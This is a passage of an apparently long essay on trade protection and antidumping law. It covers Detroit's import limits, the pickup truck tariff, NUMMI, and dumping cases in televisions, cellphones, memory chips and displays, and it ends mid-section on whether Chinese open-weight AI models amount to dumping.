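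Other signs of improvement are hard to interpret. McElroy and colleagues found that American companies used 199 hours of labor per vehicle in 1984, down from 212 in 1979. But a carmaker's hours also fall when it buys more parts from outside, and carmakers with American factories imported 2.2 million engines in 1984, four times as many as in 1980.

The companies also needed to sell fewer vehicles to avoid a loss. Ford's break-even point in North America fell from 3.6 million vehicles in 1980 to 2.1 million in 1984, and Chrysler's from 2.3 million to 1.1 million. Ford had closed seven plants and cut 60,000 jobs. But break-even sales also depend on prices:

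break-even sales = fixed costs ÷ (price − variable cost per vehicle)

A company with fixed costs of $5 billion that earns $2,000 on each vehicle before those costs has to sell 2.5 million vehicles to break even. If an import limit lets it charge $500 more, it has to sell only 2 million, without becoming more efficient. McElroy and colleagues estimated that the limit added almost $660 to the price of an American car in 1984. Chrysler's break-even point had already fallen to about 1.2 million vehicles by 1982, before the limit had much effect on prices. The company had cut its costs because it was close to bankruptcy.

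### Hours and defects

In the early 1980s, estimates of Japan's lead in productivity varied widely. One put a small car at 112 hours of labour at Ford and 47 at Mazda, and another at 150 hours in America and 80 in Japan. Some estimates included the work of making engines and other parts, and some did not. A study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) dealt with this by comparing assembly plants and adjusting for differences between them. According to MacDuffie and Pil (2012), John Krafcik began it in 1986 with four plants and had figures for 38 within eighteen months. Womack, Jones and Roos published averages for 1989 in *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990):

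| Assembly plants | Hours per car | Assembly defects per 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese companies in Japan | 16.8 | 60 |
| Japanese companies in North America | 21.2 | 65 |
| American companies in North America | 25.1 | 82 |

Eight years after the limit began, American companies still needed about 50 percent more hours per car than plants in Japan. The transplants, which employed North American workers, closed nearly half of that gap and most of the gap in defects. They had new buildings and young, carefully chosen staff. But Japan's lead predated the robots and weak yen of the early 1980s. Cusumano found in *Manufacturing Innovation* that Toyota had overtaken American carmakers in productivity as early as the 1960s.

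Repair records show that the three American companies responded differently. Crandall compared their five-point ratings in *Consumer Reports* with the Japanese average. From 1981 to 1985, Ford and Chrysler narrowed their gap in reliability by about 20 percent, while General Motors made no statistically significant progress. All three had the same protection, so the difference must lie in the companies themselves.

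Detroit caught up considerably after 1989. In the 1993 round of the MIT study, the Big Three averaged 20 hours per car and 61 defects per 100 cars, while the transplants averaged 18.2 hours and 56 defects. By then, Japan's exports had been well below the limit for years, and Detroit was competing with transplants that import barriers could not keep out. This timing suggests that competition did more than protection, though the investments of the mid-1980s may have taken years to have an effect. Assembly Magazine's *U.S. Automakers Fast Achieving Parity in Efficiency* (2006) reports a later survey, which used a broader measure of labour. The gap between the most and least productive automakers was 7.33 hours per vehicle in 2005, the smallest yet and less than half the gap in the 1990s.

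### Toyota's methods in a General Motors plant

The best evidence on what held Detroit back comes from Fremont, California. General Motors closed its plant there in 1982, when about a quarter of the workers were absent on a typical day and the union had more than 700 unresolved grievances. The plant reopened in 1984 as New United Motor Manufacturing (NUMMI), a joint venture with Toyota, which ran production. A former Toyota trainer, writing for the Lean Enterprise Institute, recalls that General Motors did not know how to make a small car profitably and wanted to use an idle plant again. Toyota felt that political pressure forced it to build cars in North America. The campaign against Japanese imports therefore helped bring Toyota's methods to General Motors, though the campaigners had not asked for this.

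About 85 percent of the venture's workers had worked at the old plant, and the UAW still represented them. According to AME, an association of manufacturers, the company promised standard industry pay and better job security in a letter of intent, and the union agreed to treat the venture as separate from General Motors. The organisation of the work changed completely. General Motors had tried never to stop the line and had inspectors look for faults in finished cars, whereas Toyota required workers to stop the line when they saw a fault, so that they could fix its cause before it spoiled more cars. The old plant used 12 percent of its space for repairing new cars and the venture used 7 percent, according to *Faster, Better, Cheaper in the History of Manufacturing*.

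By 1987 the venture needed 19 hours to assemble a car, according to Krafcik's adjusted figures, compared with 16 at Takaoka, the Toyota plant in Japan that it copied, and 31 at the General Motors plant in Framingham, Massachusetts.

The venture was an imperfect experiment because Toyota had also designed the car. It could turn applicants away, and it spent an average of 35 hours with each one. Workers who had lost their jobs once had a strong reason to cooperate. But these advantages can hardly explain the whole difference, and the results make it very hard to blame Detroit's problems on American workers or the union's presence.

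General Motors could study the NUMMI plant in California and sent managers to train there. It first copied the visible parts, such as work teams, but these alone did not produce the same results. *Point/Counterpoint* discusses a comparison in which Volvo's Uddevalla plant in Sweden, where small teams built whole cars, needed 40 hours per car, compared with 21 unadjusted hours at NUMMI. Lean Blog's *Lessons from NUMMI's Closing* (2010), drawing on experience with a General Motors manager trained at NUMMI, argues that respect for workers and time spent on the factory floor mattered more than slogans or threats. Elsewhere in the company, managers had built their careers on keeping the line moving.

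Much of Toyota's system also lay outside the factory. If workers stop the line for every bad part, the plant needs suppliers that send very few of them. In *Carwars*, Levinsohn (1997) explains that American carmakers usually sent out detailed drawings and chose the lowest bid, which gave suppliers little reason to invest in quality. The carmakers kept large stocks of parts to protect themselves from late or faulty deliveries. Japanese carmakers worked with the same suppliers for years, designed parts with them and took deliveries daily or every few hours. In 1987 a Japanese carmaker dealt directly with 200 to 300 parts makers, and General Motors with as many as 3,500. A plant manager who had learned Toyota's methods in California could not change these supplier arrangements.

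General Motors also invested heavily in robots in the 1980s, while the transplants did well with less automation. General Motors later based its worldwide production system largely on Toyota's. The two companies' joint venture built its last car in 2010, after General Motors had withdrawn.

### The truck tariff

The export limit on cars was temporary, but Detroit has had lasting protection for pickup trucks. The United States set a 25 percent tariff on imported trucks in the early 1960s, in retaliation for European duties on American chicken, and its main target was Volkswagen. Japanese companies avoided it by shipping pickups as cab chassis and adding the cargo bed in America. GAO (1978) reported that the tariff on the Subaru BRAT was only 3 percent. The BRAT was a small pickup with two seats bolted into its bed, so it counted as a passenger vehicle.

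When the Treasury reclassified cab chassis as trucks in 1980, the duty on one worth $4,000 rose from $160 to $1,000. The higher rate applied only from August, so that year's record sales of 480,547 imported pickups, reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Despite higher US tariffs, Japanese pickup truck sales zoom ahead*, are little evidence of its effect. The tariff also applied to Detroit's own imports, such as the Chevrolet LUV, which Isuzu built in Japan. Within about two years General Motors and Ford were selling their own American-built small pickups, and in 1983 Nissan began building pickups in Tennessee.

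In the early 2000s the Big Three still had 87 percent of the American pickup market. The Alliance for American Manufacturing, which represents manufacturers and the steelworkers' union, argues that sixty years of the truck tariff have refuted warnings about very high prices and less choice, and that such tariffs bring factories to America. Nissan's plant supports the claim about factories. The claim about prices and choice is harder to judge, because nobody knows what trucks would have cost without the tariff. The Autopian's *This 61-Year-Old Tariff Is Why You Cannot Buy A Cheap Imported Truck* blames the tariff for keeping cheap foreign models out. To avoid the tariff, Ford shipped vans from Europe between 2009 and 2013 with extra seats so that they would count as passenger vehicles, then took the seats out, KRDO reports. In 2024 Ford paid $365 million to settle the matter with the Justice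 Department.

With foreign pickups either taxed or built locally, Detroit could earn more on trucks than on cars, and it invested more in them. In 2018 Ford announced that it would stop selling sedans in North America. The tariff was only one reason for this shift. Gasoline was cheap for most of the 1990s, fuel-economy rules were looser for trucks, and few buyers outside North America wanted large pickups, so foreign companies had little experience with them. Detroit also moved into sport utility vehicles, most of which are subject to the low car tariff when imported. But it built many of them on pickup frames, so protection for pickups helped pay for sport utility vehicles too.

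### Market share and the bankruptcies of 2009

Neither kind of protection stopped Detroit's decline. General Motors' share of the car and truck market fell from nearly 47 percent in 1976 to less than 35 percent in 1987, the largest drop of any American carmaker, according to Indie Auto's *Bigger didn’t prove to be better for General Motors* (2021). WardsAuto's *No Breather on News Front in 1994* reports that the company's 1993 profit was its first since 1989. Cheap gasoline and the boom in trucks then helped all three Detroit carmakers, but their combined share fell below half for the first time in the summer of 2007. It was about 44 percent in 2009, when Chrysler and General Motors went bankrupt, and 38 percent by 2024.

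The bankruptcies had several causes that trade policy did not create. Gasoline passed $4 a gallon in the summer of 2008, and buyers abandoned large vehicles as they had in 1979. The financial crisis then cut American sales of cars and light trucks from about 16 million in 2007 to 10.4 million in 2009. The truck tariff probably made the gasoline shock worse, because it had encouraged Detroit to depend on the vehicles that used the most fuel.

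General Motors also owed former workers large sums in pensions and health care. It told the government in February 2009 that these had cost $103 billion over fifteen years, or about $7 billion a year. Such costs do not fall when sales do, so $7 billion comes to $1,400 per vehicle if the company sells 5 million and more than $2,300 if it sells 3 million. The company had promised most of these benefits before 1981, when it had few foreign rivals. The export limit may have made it easier to keep those promises by reducing the pressure to cut labour costs.

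Ford had the same union as GM and Chrysler, similar obligations and just as much protection, and it also depended on trucks. It avoided bankruptcy largely because it had mortgaged most of its assets to borrow more than $23 billion in late 2006, before credit became scarce.

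## What happened where dumping duties were imposed

Detroit had a quota on Japanese cars and a tariff on foreign trucks, but it never won a dumping duty. Several American electronics companies did win dumping cases against Japanese imports, so their later history is better evidence of what such a duty can protect.

### Television sets

American television makers complained to the Treasury in March 1968. The Treasury found dumping in December 1970, and the Tariff Commission, as the ITC was then called, found injury three months later. Ten of the industry's fifteen companies had lost money in 1970. Nevin (1979) describes what followed in *Enforcing the Antidumping Laws*. John Nevin was chairman of Zenith, a leading television maker, so he had a stake in the case, but he quotes many of the government's memos.

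The Treasury collected about $1 million in the first year or so, then stopped for six years without announcing it. It had also relied on the prices that importers declared, many of which were false. The Japanese makers had agreed on minimum export prices in 1963. Importers declared those minimums to Customs, and some then took secret rebates. Alexander's, a department store chain that pleaded guilty to customs fraud, declared $72 a set but paid about $47. If the fair value of such a set was $80, the dumping margin was 11 percent on the declared price and 70 percent on the true one.

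In 1978 the Customs Service stopped relying on the companies' figures for prices in Japan and used the ones they had reported to Japan's tax authorities. The resulting bill was $400 million for television sets imported between 1972 and early 1977. Japan's government protested, and the Treasury cut the bill to $46 million by charging only for imports up to June 1973. A year later it was still letting importers pay part of that with promissory notes. In 1980 the U.S. government settled for a fraction of the original bill.

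A quota restricted imports more than the duty did. Japan's exports of colour televisions to the United States jumped from 1.04 million in 1975 to 2.53 million in 1976, and a 1977 agreement held them to 1.75 million a year. In a side letter, Washington promised Japan it would urge the ITC to drop its own investigation of television dumping. Taiwan and South Korea then shipped more sets, until Washington negotiated limits with them too. Japanese companies could also get around the quota by assembling televisions in America.

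Most of the American companies left the business. Motorola sold its television division to Matsushita in 1974, Philips bought Magnavox that year, and Sanyo bought Warwick, which made sets for Sears, in 1976. Nevin counts 60,000 lost jobs between 1973 and 1977. Zenith lasted longest, until the South Korean company LG took control in 1995.

American buyers benefited, since television prices rose by only about 2 percent in a decade when wages and the prices of industrial goods doubled. Nevin attributes the low prices to dumping, but transistors and integrated circuits were also making televisions much cheaper to build. Because the Treasury left the duty uncollected for so long, the case cannot show whether collecting it promptly would have saved the industry.

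### Cellular telephones

In late 1984 Motorola, General Electric and E.F. Johnson accused nine Japanese companies of dumping cellular telephones, which had been on sale in America for about a year. Motorola alleged margins of 45 to 111 percent. The Commerce Department set fair value at each company's costs plus 8 percent, as it later did with minivans. *An economic examination of 'less than fair value' pricing by Japanese producers* (1986), a study from Virginia Tech, gives the results. The last column below shows the price each company was charging, calculated from the final margin by assuming that the margin was the same on every phone.

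| Company | Preliminary margin | Final margin | Implied price as a share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matsushita | | 106.6% | 52% |
| NEC | | 95.57% | 55% |
| Mitsubishi | 21.94% | 87.83% | 57% |
| Oki | | 9.72% | 98% |
| Hitachi | 20.9% | 2.99% | 105% |
| Toshiba | 4.77% | None | At least 108% |

Hitachi owed a duty even though it was apparently charging 5 percent more than its phones cost. Matsushita and NEC seem to have sold theirs for about half of cost. That is weaker evidence of dumping than it looks, because the department studied April to November 1984, when hardly anyone owned a cellular phone, and included research and development in its cost figures. Suppose a phone costs $800 to build and its design cost $10 million. If investigators assign the whole design cost to the 10,000 phones sold in the first year, each phone costs $1,800. If they spread it over 100,000 phones, each costs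 $900. A company that expects to sell 100,000 can sensibly charge $1,200 from the start, but investigators who look only at the first year will find a dumping margin of 62 percent.

The ITC found injury in December 1985 and the duties took effect. Motorola went on to lead the world market until 1998, when Nokia, a Finnish company it had not accused of dumping, overtook it. Motorola later spun off its phone business, which now belongs to the Chinese company Lenovo. The duties may have helped Motorola at home in the early years, but it had sold the first commercial handheld phone before it filed the complaint, and it also won customers in countries where the American duties did not apply.

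Some American companies depended on the Japanese phones named in the dumping case. AT&T sold phones made by Hitachi, and Audiovox sold phones made by Toshiba. Both avoided the duty on Matsushita's phones, which was more than the phones' price.

### Memory chips

The most important case concerned DRAMs, the chips that hold a computer's working memory. Their price collapsed in 1985 as demand for computers slowed and new Japanese factories opened. Micron, a small company in Idaho, filed a dumping complaint that June against Japanese 64-kilobit DRAMs. Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor followed with one against EPROMs, chips that keep their contents when the power is off. In December the Commerce Department opened a third case, against higher-capacity DRAMs, without a request from a company.

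The government imposed duties of about 12 to 35 percent on the 64-kilobit chips in 1986. That summer it suspended the other two cases in return for an agreement with Japan. Arnold attributes the agreement at least partly to the dumping laws. Every quarter, the department would set a minimum price for each Japanese company, based on the company's own costs plus 8 percent. Japan would also monitor its companies' prices in other countries. Without that clause, a computer maker in Taiwan could have bought Japanese chips for less than a computer maker in Texas could. Japan also gave assurances about opening its own chip market. In 1987 President Reagan decided that Japan was not honoring the agreement and put 100 percent tariffs on $300 million worth of other Japanese goods.

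The agreement came too late for most American DRAM makers. Intel and most of its American competitors had already left the business, and only Micron and Texas Instruments still sold many DRAMs on the open market. Micron lost money in 1986 and 1987 but made a large profit in 1988, when DRAMs were scarce and expensive. In 1998 it bought the memory business of Texas Instruments, and it is now one of the world's three largest DRAM makers. American companies kept more of the EPROM market, where they were still strong when the agreement began.

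The agreement hurt American computer makers, who struggled to get enough DRAMs in 1988. Some delayed products or raised prices. The shortage was partly due to booming demand, but the price floors and the Japanese government's guidance on output also discouraged companies from competing for sales. Japanese chip makers earned high profits on the chips they sold, much as the carmakers had under the export limit.

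The agreement also helped Samsung and other South Korean companies, which were just entering the business. The price floors did not apply to them, so they could undercut Japanese companies and still earn more than they would have in an open price war. By the early 1990s Samsung was the world's largest DRAM maker. Micron filed a dumping complaint against the South Korean companies in 1992 and won duties, most of them small.

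### Flat-panel displays

In July 1990 a group of small American companies accused Japan of dumping flat screens for laptops and other equipment. A year later the Commerce Department set a duty of 62.67 percent on active-matrix liquid-crystal displays, the kind that became standard in laptops, and 7.02 percent on electroluminescent displays, a more specialised type. In August 1991 the ITC found that the imports had injured American industry.

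The American companies made few active-matrix screens and could not supply the large orders that computer makers needed. Apple, Compaq and IBM had opposed the duty, which gave them a reason to build laptops abroad because it applied to screens but not to finished computers. A company that put a $1,000 screen into a laptop in California had to pay a $627 duty, which it could avoid by doing the same work in Ireland and shipping the laptop to America. Apple and Compaq were among the companies that moved laptop assembly overseas in response.

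In 1993 the department revoked the larger duty after OIS Optical Imaging Systems, the main petitioner that made active-matrix screens, said it no longer wanted the duty. OIS closed in 1998. Planar, another petitioner, survived by making electroluminescent displays for medical and industrial equipment. Japan later lost much of the market for laptop and television screens to South Korea and Taiwan.

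The duty on displays shows most clearly how a duty on a part can hurt the industry that uses it. The equivalent for a carmaker would be a duty on imported engines but not on imported cars. The damage was large because American companies could offer almost no substitutes for the imported displays, whereas Micron and Texas Instruments could supply some of the DRAMs that computer makers wanted.

### Protection without a duty

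The cases over cars and televisions both led to settlements or quotas, a common result. Prusa (1991), in *The Selection of Antidumping Cases for ITC Determination*, counted the outcomes of 395 American dumping cases from 1980 to 1988.

| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 135 | 34% |
| Withdrawn or settled | 108 | 27% |
| No injury, preliminary ruling | 65 | 16% |
| No injury, final ruling | 56 | 14% |
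| No dumping | 24 | 6% |
| Petition dismissed | 7 | 2% |

Metal producers, mainly steel companies, brought 100 of the 108 cases that ended in withdrawal or settlement. Steel quotas that Washington negotiated with foreign governments replaced many of these cases.

A case can affect trade long before it ends. Once the Commerce Department makes a preliminary finding of dumping, importers must post a bond or cash deposit. If the case succeeds, they pay an estimated duty on each shipment, which the department may recalculate later. If an importer deposits 10 percent on $1 million worth of steel, or $100,000, and a review then finds a margin of 40 percent, it owes another $300,000 on steel it has already sold. It can protect itself by raising prices at once or by buying from a country not under investigation. In the 1970s importers could wait years to learn what they owed, since duties came an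 average of 3 to 3½ years after the finding of dumping, according to GAO.

Foreign companies also have to pay for their defence. Arnold cites a description of a questionnaire of about 100 pages, in English, which asked for details of nearly every American sale over six months. If a company failed to answer in time, the department could use the "best information available", which usually meant the accuser's figures. In 224 rulings, the average margin was 66.7 percent when the department did this and 27.9 percent when it did not. Some of the companies that failed to answer may have had more to hide, but the gap gives exporters a strong reason to cooperate or settle. An industry that loses can also try again. American flower growers failed twice under the escape clause and then turned to the laws on dumping and subsidies. By 1989 they had prompted 49 investigations, and they won protection by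 targeting imports of one kind of flower at a time.

In Prusa's account, each side compares a settlement with the gamble of a final ruling. It settles if

profit from settling ≥ *p* × profit with a duty + (1 − *p*) × profit without a duty − legal costs

where *p* is the chance that the ITC finds injury. Suppose *p* is 60 percent and each side would spend $5 million on lawyers. The American company would earn $100 million with a duty and $40 million without one, so a ruling is worth $71 million to it on average. The foreign company would earn $20 million with a duty and $80 million without one, so a ruling is worth $39 million. If both raise their prices instead, and earn $85 million and $60 million, both are better off, and their customers pay for it.

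Private deals of this kind are illegal, according to *The Economic Effects of Withdrawn Antidumping Investigations* (Taylor 2001). Companies may cooperate to file a complaint, and the government may negotiate a settlement, but antitrust law forbids rivals to agree on prices by themselves. American producers of ferrosilicon, a metal used in making steel, nevertheless formed a cartel in 1989 and cut their output. They then used their falling sales as evidence of injury and won duties against five foreign competitors in 1993. When Brazilian imports arrived, the cartel invited the Brazilians to join, then won duties against them too when they did not accept. Courts later found members of the cartel guilty.

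### What happens to prices and imports

GAO's *The Treasury Department's Administration of the Antidumping Act of 1921* (1978) concluded that an investigation created enough uncertainty to change the price or quantity of imports. GAO had little data to test this, but economists have since measured it. Robert Staiger and Frank Wolak studied American cases from 1980 to 1985 and found that imports of the accused goods fell by about half in the period after a filing, according to Taylor's review. But an ITC study of eight products found a significant fall during the investigation for only three, and Ann Harrison found no clear effect of investigations on import prices. Hartigan and colleagues found that the share prices of protected companies rose during investigations even when no duty followed, which suggests that investors expected some benefit from the case itself.

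Economists agree more about the duties. Prusa estimated in *On the Spread and Impact of Antidumping* (1999) that duties cut the value of the affected imports by 30 to 50 percent on average, and that settled cases cut it by almost as much. An earlier article, *Why are so many antidumping petitions withdrawn?* (reprinted as Prusa 2021), reported that withdrawn cases affected trade at least as much as those that ended in duties. This led many economists to suspect that a withdrawn complaint signaled a secret deal.

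Taylor tested that suspicion and mostly rejected it. Earlier studies had grouped complaints that companies simply dropped with cases that ended in official trade limits, which were bound to reduce imports. Taylor used monthly data on American cases from 1990 to 1997 and kept only those withdrawn without any known agreement. After most of these withdrawals, prices fell, imports rose, or little changed. Only a few cases looked like collusion. Baran (2015), in *The Impact of Antidumping on EU Trade*, found that in Europe between 1992 and 2010, duties reduced imports for a long time, while withdrawn or rejected complaints did so only briefly. An accusation can therefore protect a company for some months, but lasting protection usually takes a duty or an official agreement.

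A more recent paper, Khederlarian and Steinbach's *Pre-Trends and Trade Effects of Temporary Trade Barriers*, covers American investigations from 1993 to 2015. Over the six years before a case, imports from the accused countries gradually rose by 50 percent and their prices gradually fell by 16 percent, compared with similar goods that nobody accused. A foreign industry that is steadily becoming more efficient would produce this pattern, whereas a short campaign to ruin competitors would probably cause a sudden drop in price. The trend also affects estimates of what duties do, because if imports would otherwise have kept growing, a duty that holds them level has reduced them relative to where they would have been.

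### What duties do for the protected companies

Motorola and Micron stayed in business for decades after their cases, and OIS did not. A few well-known cases are not enough to separate the effect of a duty from everything else that happened to a company, so economists have compared large numbers of protected and unprotected firms.

Konings and Vandenbussche (2008), in *Heterogeneous responses of firms to trade protection*, studied 4,799 European firms in industries that brought dumping complaints between 1996 and 1998. They compared firms that won protection with similar firms in industries that had never asked for it. The protected firms' productivity rose by 2 to 8 percent on average, but they had started out behind the comparison firms and never caught up. Firms with low initial productivity improved, while those near the top of their industry became less productive.

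Their measure of productivity uses the value of what a firm sells, so a duty can raise measured productivity simply by raising prices. They acknowledge this problem and tried to correct for it. Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 tonnes of steel pipe that sells for $100 a tonne. After a duty, they make 950 tonnes that sell for $110 a tonne. Sales per worker rise from $1,000 to $1,045, although each worker makes 5 percent less pipe.

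In *Plant-Level Responses to Antidumping Duties*, Pierce (2011) used US Census Bureau data that record, for some factories, how much they produce as well as what they sell it for. He compared factories whose products won duties between 1988 and 1996 with factories whose industries had applied and been turned down. Productivity measured by sales rose by 3 to 7 percent at the protected factories, but productivity measured in physical units fell, and it fell further where the duties were higher.

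Prices and markups explain the difference. For each additional percentage point of duty, averaged over imports from all countries, markups over variable cost rose by 0.3 points and prices by 3 percent. The price estimate seems too large to take literally, since a one-point duty should not raise prices by 3 percent, but its direction agrees with the other results. Pierce also found that inefficient factories without protection stopped making the product or closed, while those with protection carried on, which lowered the average efficiency of protected factories.

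These results apply best to simple goods such as steel, food and textiles, because the Census Bureau seldom asks for quantities when products vary a lot. Pierce gave more weight to underrepresented kinds of factory and got similar results, but the study still provides little evidence about phones or chips. In a second study of the same population, *Antidumping Duties and Plant-Level Restructuring*, Pierce (2013) looked for signs that protected factories had modernised. They used slightly more capital per worker, but only where a duty had lasted long enough, and the skills of their workforce changed little.

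The European and American findings conflict less than they seem to, since a weak firm that survives because of a duty can improve and still be worse than the competitors that would have replaced it. In Europe, about 1.8 percent of protected firms left the market, compared with 3 percent of similar unprotected firms.

### Why weak and strong firms respond differently

Konings and Vandenbussche explain the split by the cost of modernising. A new production line costs the same however much a firm sells, so it is worth buying only if the firm sells enough. Suppose the line costs $10 million and saves $20 a unit. A weak firm that expects to sell 300,000 units would save only $6 million, so it does not buy the line. If a duty doubled its sales, the firm would save $12 million, enough to justify the investment.

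A strong firm has usually bought the new line already. The next improvement might also cost $10 million but save only $2 a unit. The firm would save $2 million on a million units, and only $2.4 million even if a duty raised its sales by a fifth. It has little reason to invest more, and with fewer foreign rivals it risks less by not investing.

Strong firms can also lose from protection directly. They tend to be exporters, so other countries may retaliate against them, and they often buy imported parts that a duty makes more expensive. Vandenbussche (2009), in *Antidumping protection hurts good firms*, concludes that protection can help unproductive firms restructure but tends to hurt productive firms and exporters. The European data did not record which firms exported, so this part of the explanation is inferred from other research.

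Both cases have parallels in electronics. Micron was small and short of money in 1985, and a few years of higher prices may well have paid for factories it could not otherwise have built. Apple and Compaq were strong companies that depended on imported screens, so the duty on displays only raised their costs.

### How often dumping is predatory

Predatory pricing pays only if the company later earns back its losses, with interest. Arnold sets out what this requires:

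- **Deep pockets.** The predator usually loses more than its victim, because it sells more. If it loses $50 on each of 900,000 units and the victim loses $50 on each of 100,000, it is losing $45 million to the victim's $5 million.
- **A victim that cannot borrow.** If lenders know that the low prices are temporary, they will lend the victim enough to survive.
- **Factories that disappear.** A bankrupt company's plant can go to a new owner, who keeps competing. This happened with American airlines in the 1980s.
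- **Barriers to new rivals.** Otherwise others will enter as soon as the predator raises its prices.

These conditions are rarely all met. Arnold cites Roland Koller's study of 23 American antitrust cases in which companies had been found guilty of predatory pricing. Koller thought that only seven had probably attempted it, and that four had some success. Those cases concerned domestic companies, but the pattern of dumping complaints suggests that predation is no more common among importers. According to Prusa, about 70 percent of American petitions from 1980 on were part of a group that accused several countries at once. For such imports to be predatory, companies in several countries would have to share the losses and then keep prices high together.

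Japan's television makers are a better candidate for predatory dumping, because profits from a protected home market could cover losses abroad and American companies could not retaliate by selling in Japan. Zenith accused them of this in an antitrust suit. The Supreme Court ruled against Zenith five to four in 1986, largely because the majority found the scheme implausible. After two decades of alleged predation, Zenith and RCA still had the two largest shares of the American market, and the Japanese companies had shown no sign of being able to charge monopoly prices.

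DRAMs came closer to the pattern, since most American makers left the business and prices then rose. But the American government had itself asked for minimum prices, and Samsung's growth soon gave buyers another supplier, so Japanese companies had little time to profit from having fewer American competitors.

Defenders of the dumping laws reply that predation is the wrong test because the laws exist to relieve injured industries, which is how the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Remedies* (2020) describes them. Howell's argument about protected home markets gives another reason to act against non-predatory dumping.

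But the dumping laws are poorly designed to help an injured industry recover. Unlike the escape clause, they do not limit protection to a fixed period or encourage companies to say how they will adjust. When Arnold wrote in 1994, some American duties had been in force for more than 25 years. The trade agreement of that year requires governments to review each duty after five years, but lets them renew it if they expect the dumping and the injury to continue or return.

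## Are Chinese AI models being dumped?

In July 2026 some American investors and commentators began to accuse China of dumping AI. They were reacting to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that roughly matched the best public American models of a few months earlier. K3 is an open-weight model, which means that Moonshot publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, modify and run it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word.

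A dumping case needs a sale and a price, and many Americans who use Chinese models never buy anything from China.

| How an American company uses the model | Whom it pays | What the Chinese developer earns |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads the weights and runs them itself | Its own computing suppliers | Usually nothing |
| Has an American host run the model | The host | Usually nothing |
| Sends queries to the developer's own service | The developer | A price per token |

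Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on computers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of a congressional investigation. Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

### Who calls it dumping

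The argument began with a post by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI. Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment. If customers can get a nearly equal model at a much lower price, American labs earn less and have less to spend on their next model. Ball also attributed China's releases partly to "the normal Chinese strategy of aggressive exports" (quoted in Stout, 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*).

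Others turned this into a charge of dumping, in posts collected by The AI Daily Brief's podcast episode *The Fight Over Which AI Models You Can Use* (2026). The investor Haseeb Qureshi said Ball's point was that releasing the weights of a leading model is "effectively dumping". A poster called GrowingDaniel wrote, "What China is doing in AI is called dumping." On this account, China subsidises its companies so that they can sell at a loss until their foreign competitors go out of business, then raise prices. GrowingDaniel said China had done the same in steel and cars.

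Neither Qureshi nor GrowingDaniel wanted import barriers. Qureshi opposed government intervention. GrowingDaniel noted that companies seeking protection often allege dumping, and thought that stopping open weights was "virtually impossible".

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, asked whether releasing Linux, the free operating system, had been dumping too. Qureshi replied that Chinese labs lose a lot of money and that the state encourages them to. Linux is different in that respect, but the difference is mostly about motive, which is irrelevant under dumping law. David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition, which would benefit Ball's employer.

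American officials have been less specific. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that "open source is not open season on American IP". That is a complaint about theft, though Stout treats it as one about dumping too. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said the government was looking closely at how China was "propagating its AI development", according to OODA Loop's *China’s ‘AI for All’ Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook*.

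People also use carmaking to make the opposite point. *The Small Engine That Could*, an essay by ace8, presents Detroit's hubris as a lesson for Silicon Valley and faults General Motors for pursuing power after the market had begun to reward efficiency. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, compared using the most advanced AI for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods." If Krikorian is right, American labs face the problem Detroit had in 1979, when it made too few of the cheap, economical cars that buyers wanted.

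### The House committees' case

The most detailed case against Chinese models is *Beijing's AI Playbook*, which the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China published on 20 November 2026. The two chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, argue in its foreword that:

1. Leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, and state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing keep them going.
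2. They can therefore offer prices that American developers struggle to match.
3. They used fake accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities.
4. American companies adopt the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough.
5. Once customers depend on the models, the terms get worse. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

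*Joint Investigation Report* (2026), an announcement from the House Select Committee on China, accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted". In it, the committee chairmen compare Chinese AI models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was affordable and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment.

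This argument is closer to a charge of predatory pricing than of dumping, because the harm comes mainly once customers can no longer leave. The chairmen also have evidence that the strategy is official. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have written of combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

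### Is a model an imported good?

American dumping law covers only sales of merchandise. A free download is not a sale, and data sent over the internet is probably not merchandise, because the American tariff schedule excludes "telecommunications transmissions" from the goods it covers.

A federal appeals court took a similar view in 2015, in *ClearCorrect v. ITC*. A company had sent digital models of teeth from Pakistan to Texas, where its partner used them to make dental aligners. The ITC wanted to block the files because they infringed patents, but the court ruled that the agency's power over imported "articles" covered only material things. The ruling does not settle the question for AI models, because the case concerned patents and dumping law uses the word "merchandise" rather than "articles".

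The best precedent for the other side is *United States v. Eurodif*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2009. American power companies had paid a European company to enrich raw uranium that they supplied. The Court let the Commerce Department treat this as a sale of goods, although the company called it a service. But the enriched uranium physically crossed the border, whereas an American who pays to query a model in China receives only text.

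Members of the World Trade Organization agreed in 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions and have renewed the ban several times. The 2024 renewal was due to expire at the next ministerial conference or on 31 March 2026, whichever came first. The end of the ban would remove one international obstacle to an American duty on AI models, but the United States would still need a new law to impose one.

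The usual dumping calculation also doesn't work for free downloads, because the dumping margin is a percentage of the export price. When that price is zero, the percentage is undefined, and a percentage duty raises no money. Washington could try to charge a fixed sum per download instead, but one copy is enough to supply the whole country. The existing law could more plausibly apply to paid queries, if a court agreed to treat them as goods.

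### Prices in China and abroad

Published weights cost nothing in China or abroad, so only the price of paid queries could show a gap between the two.

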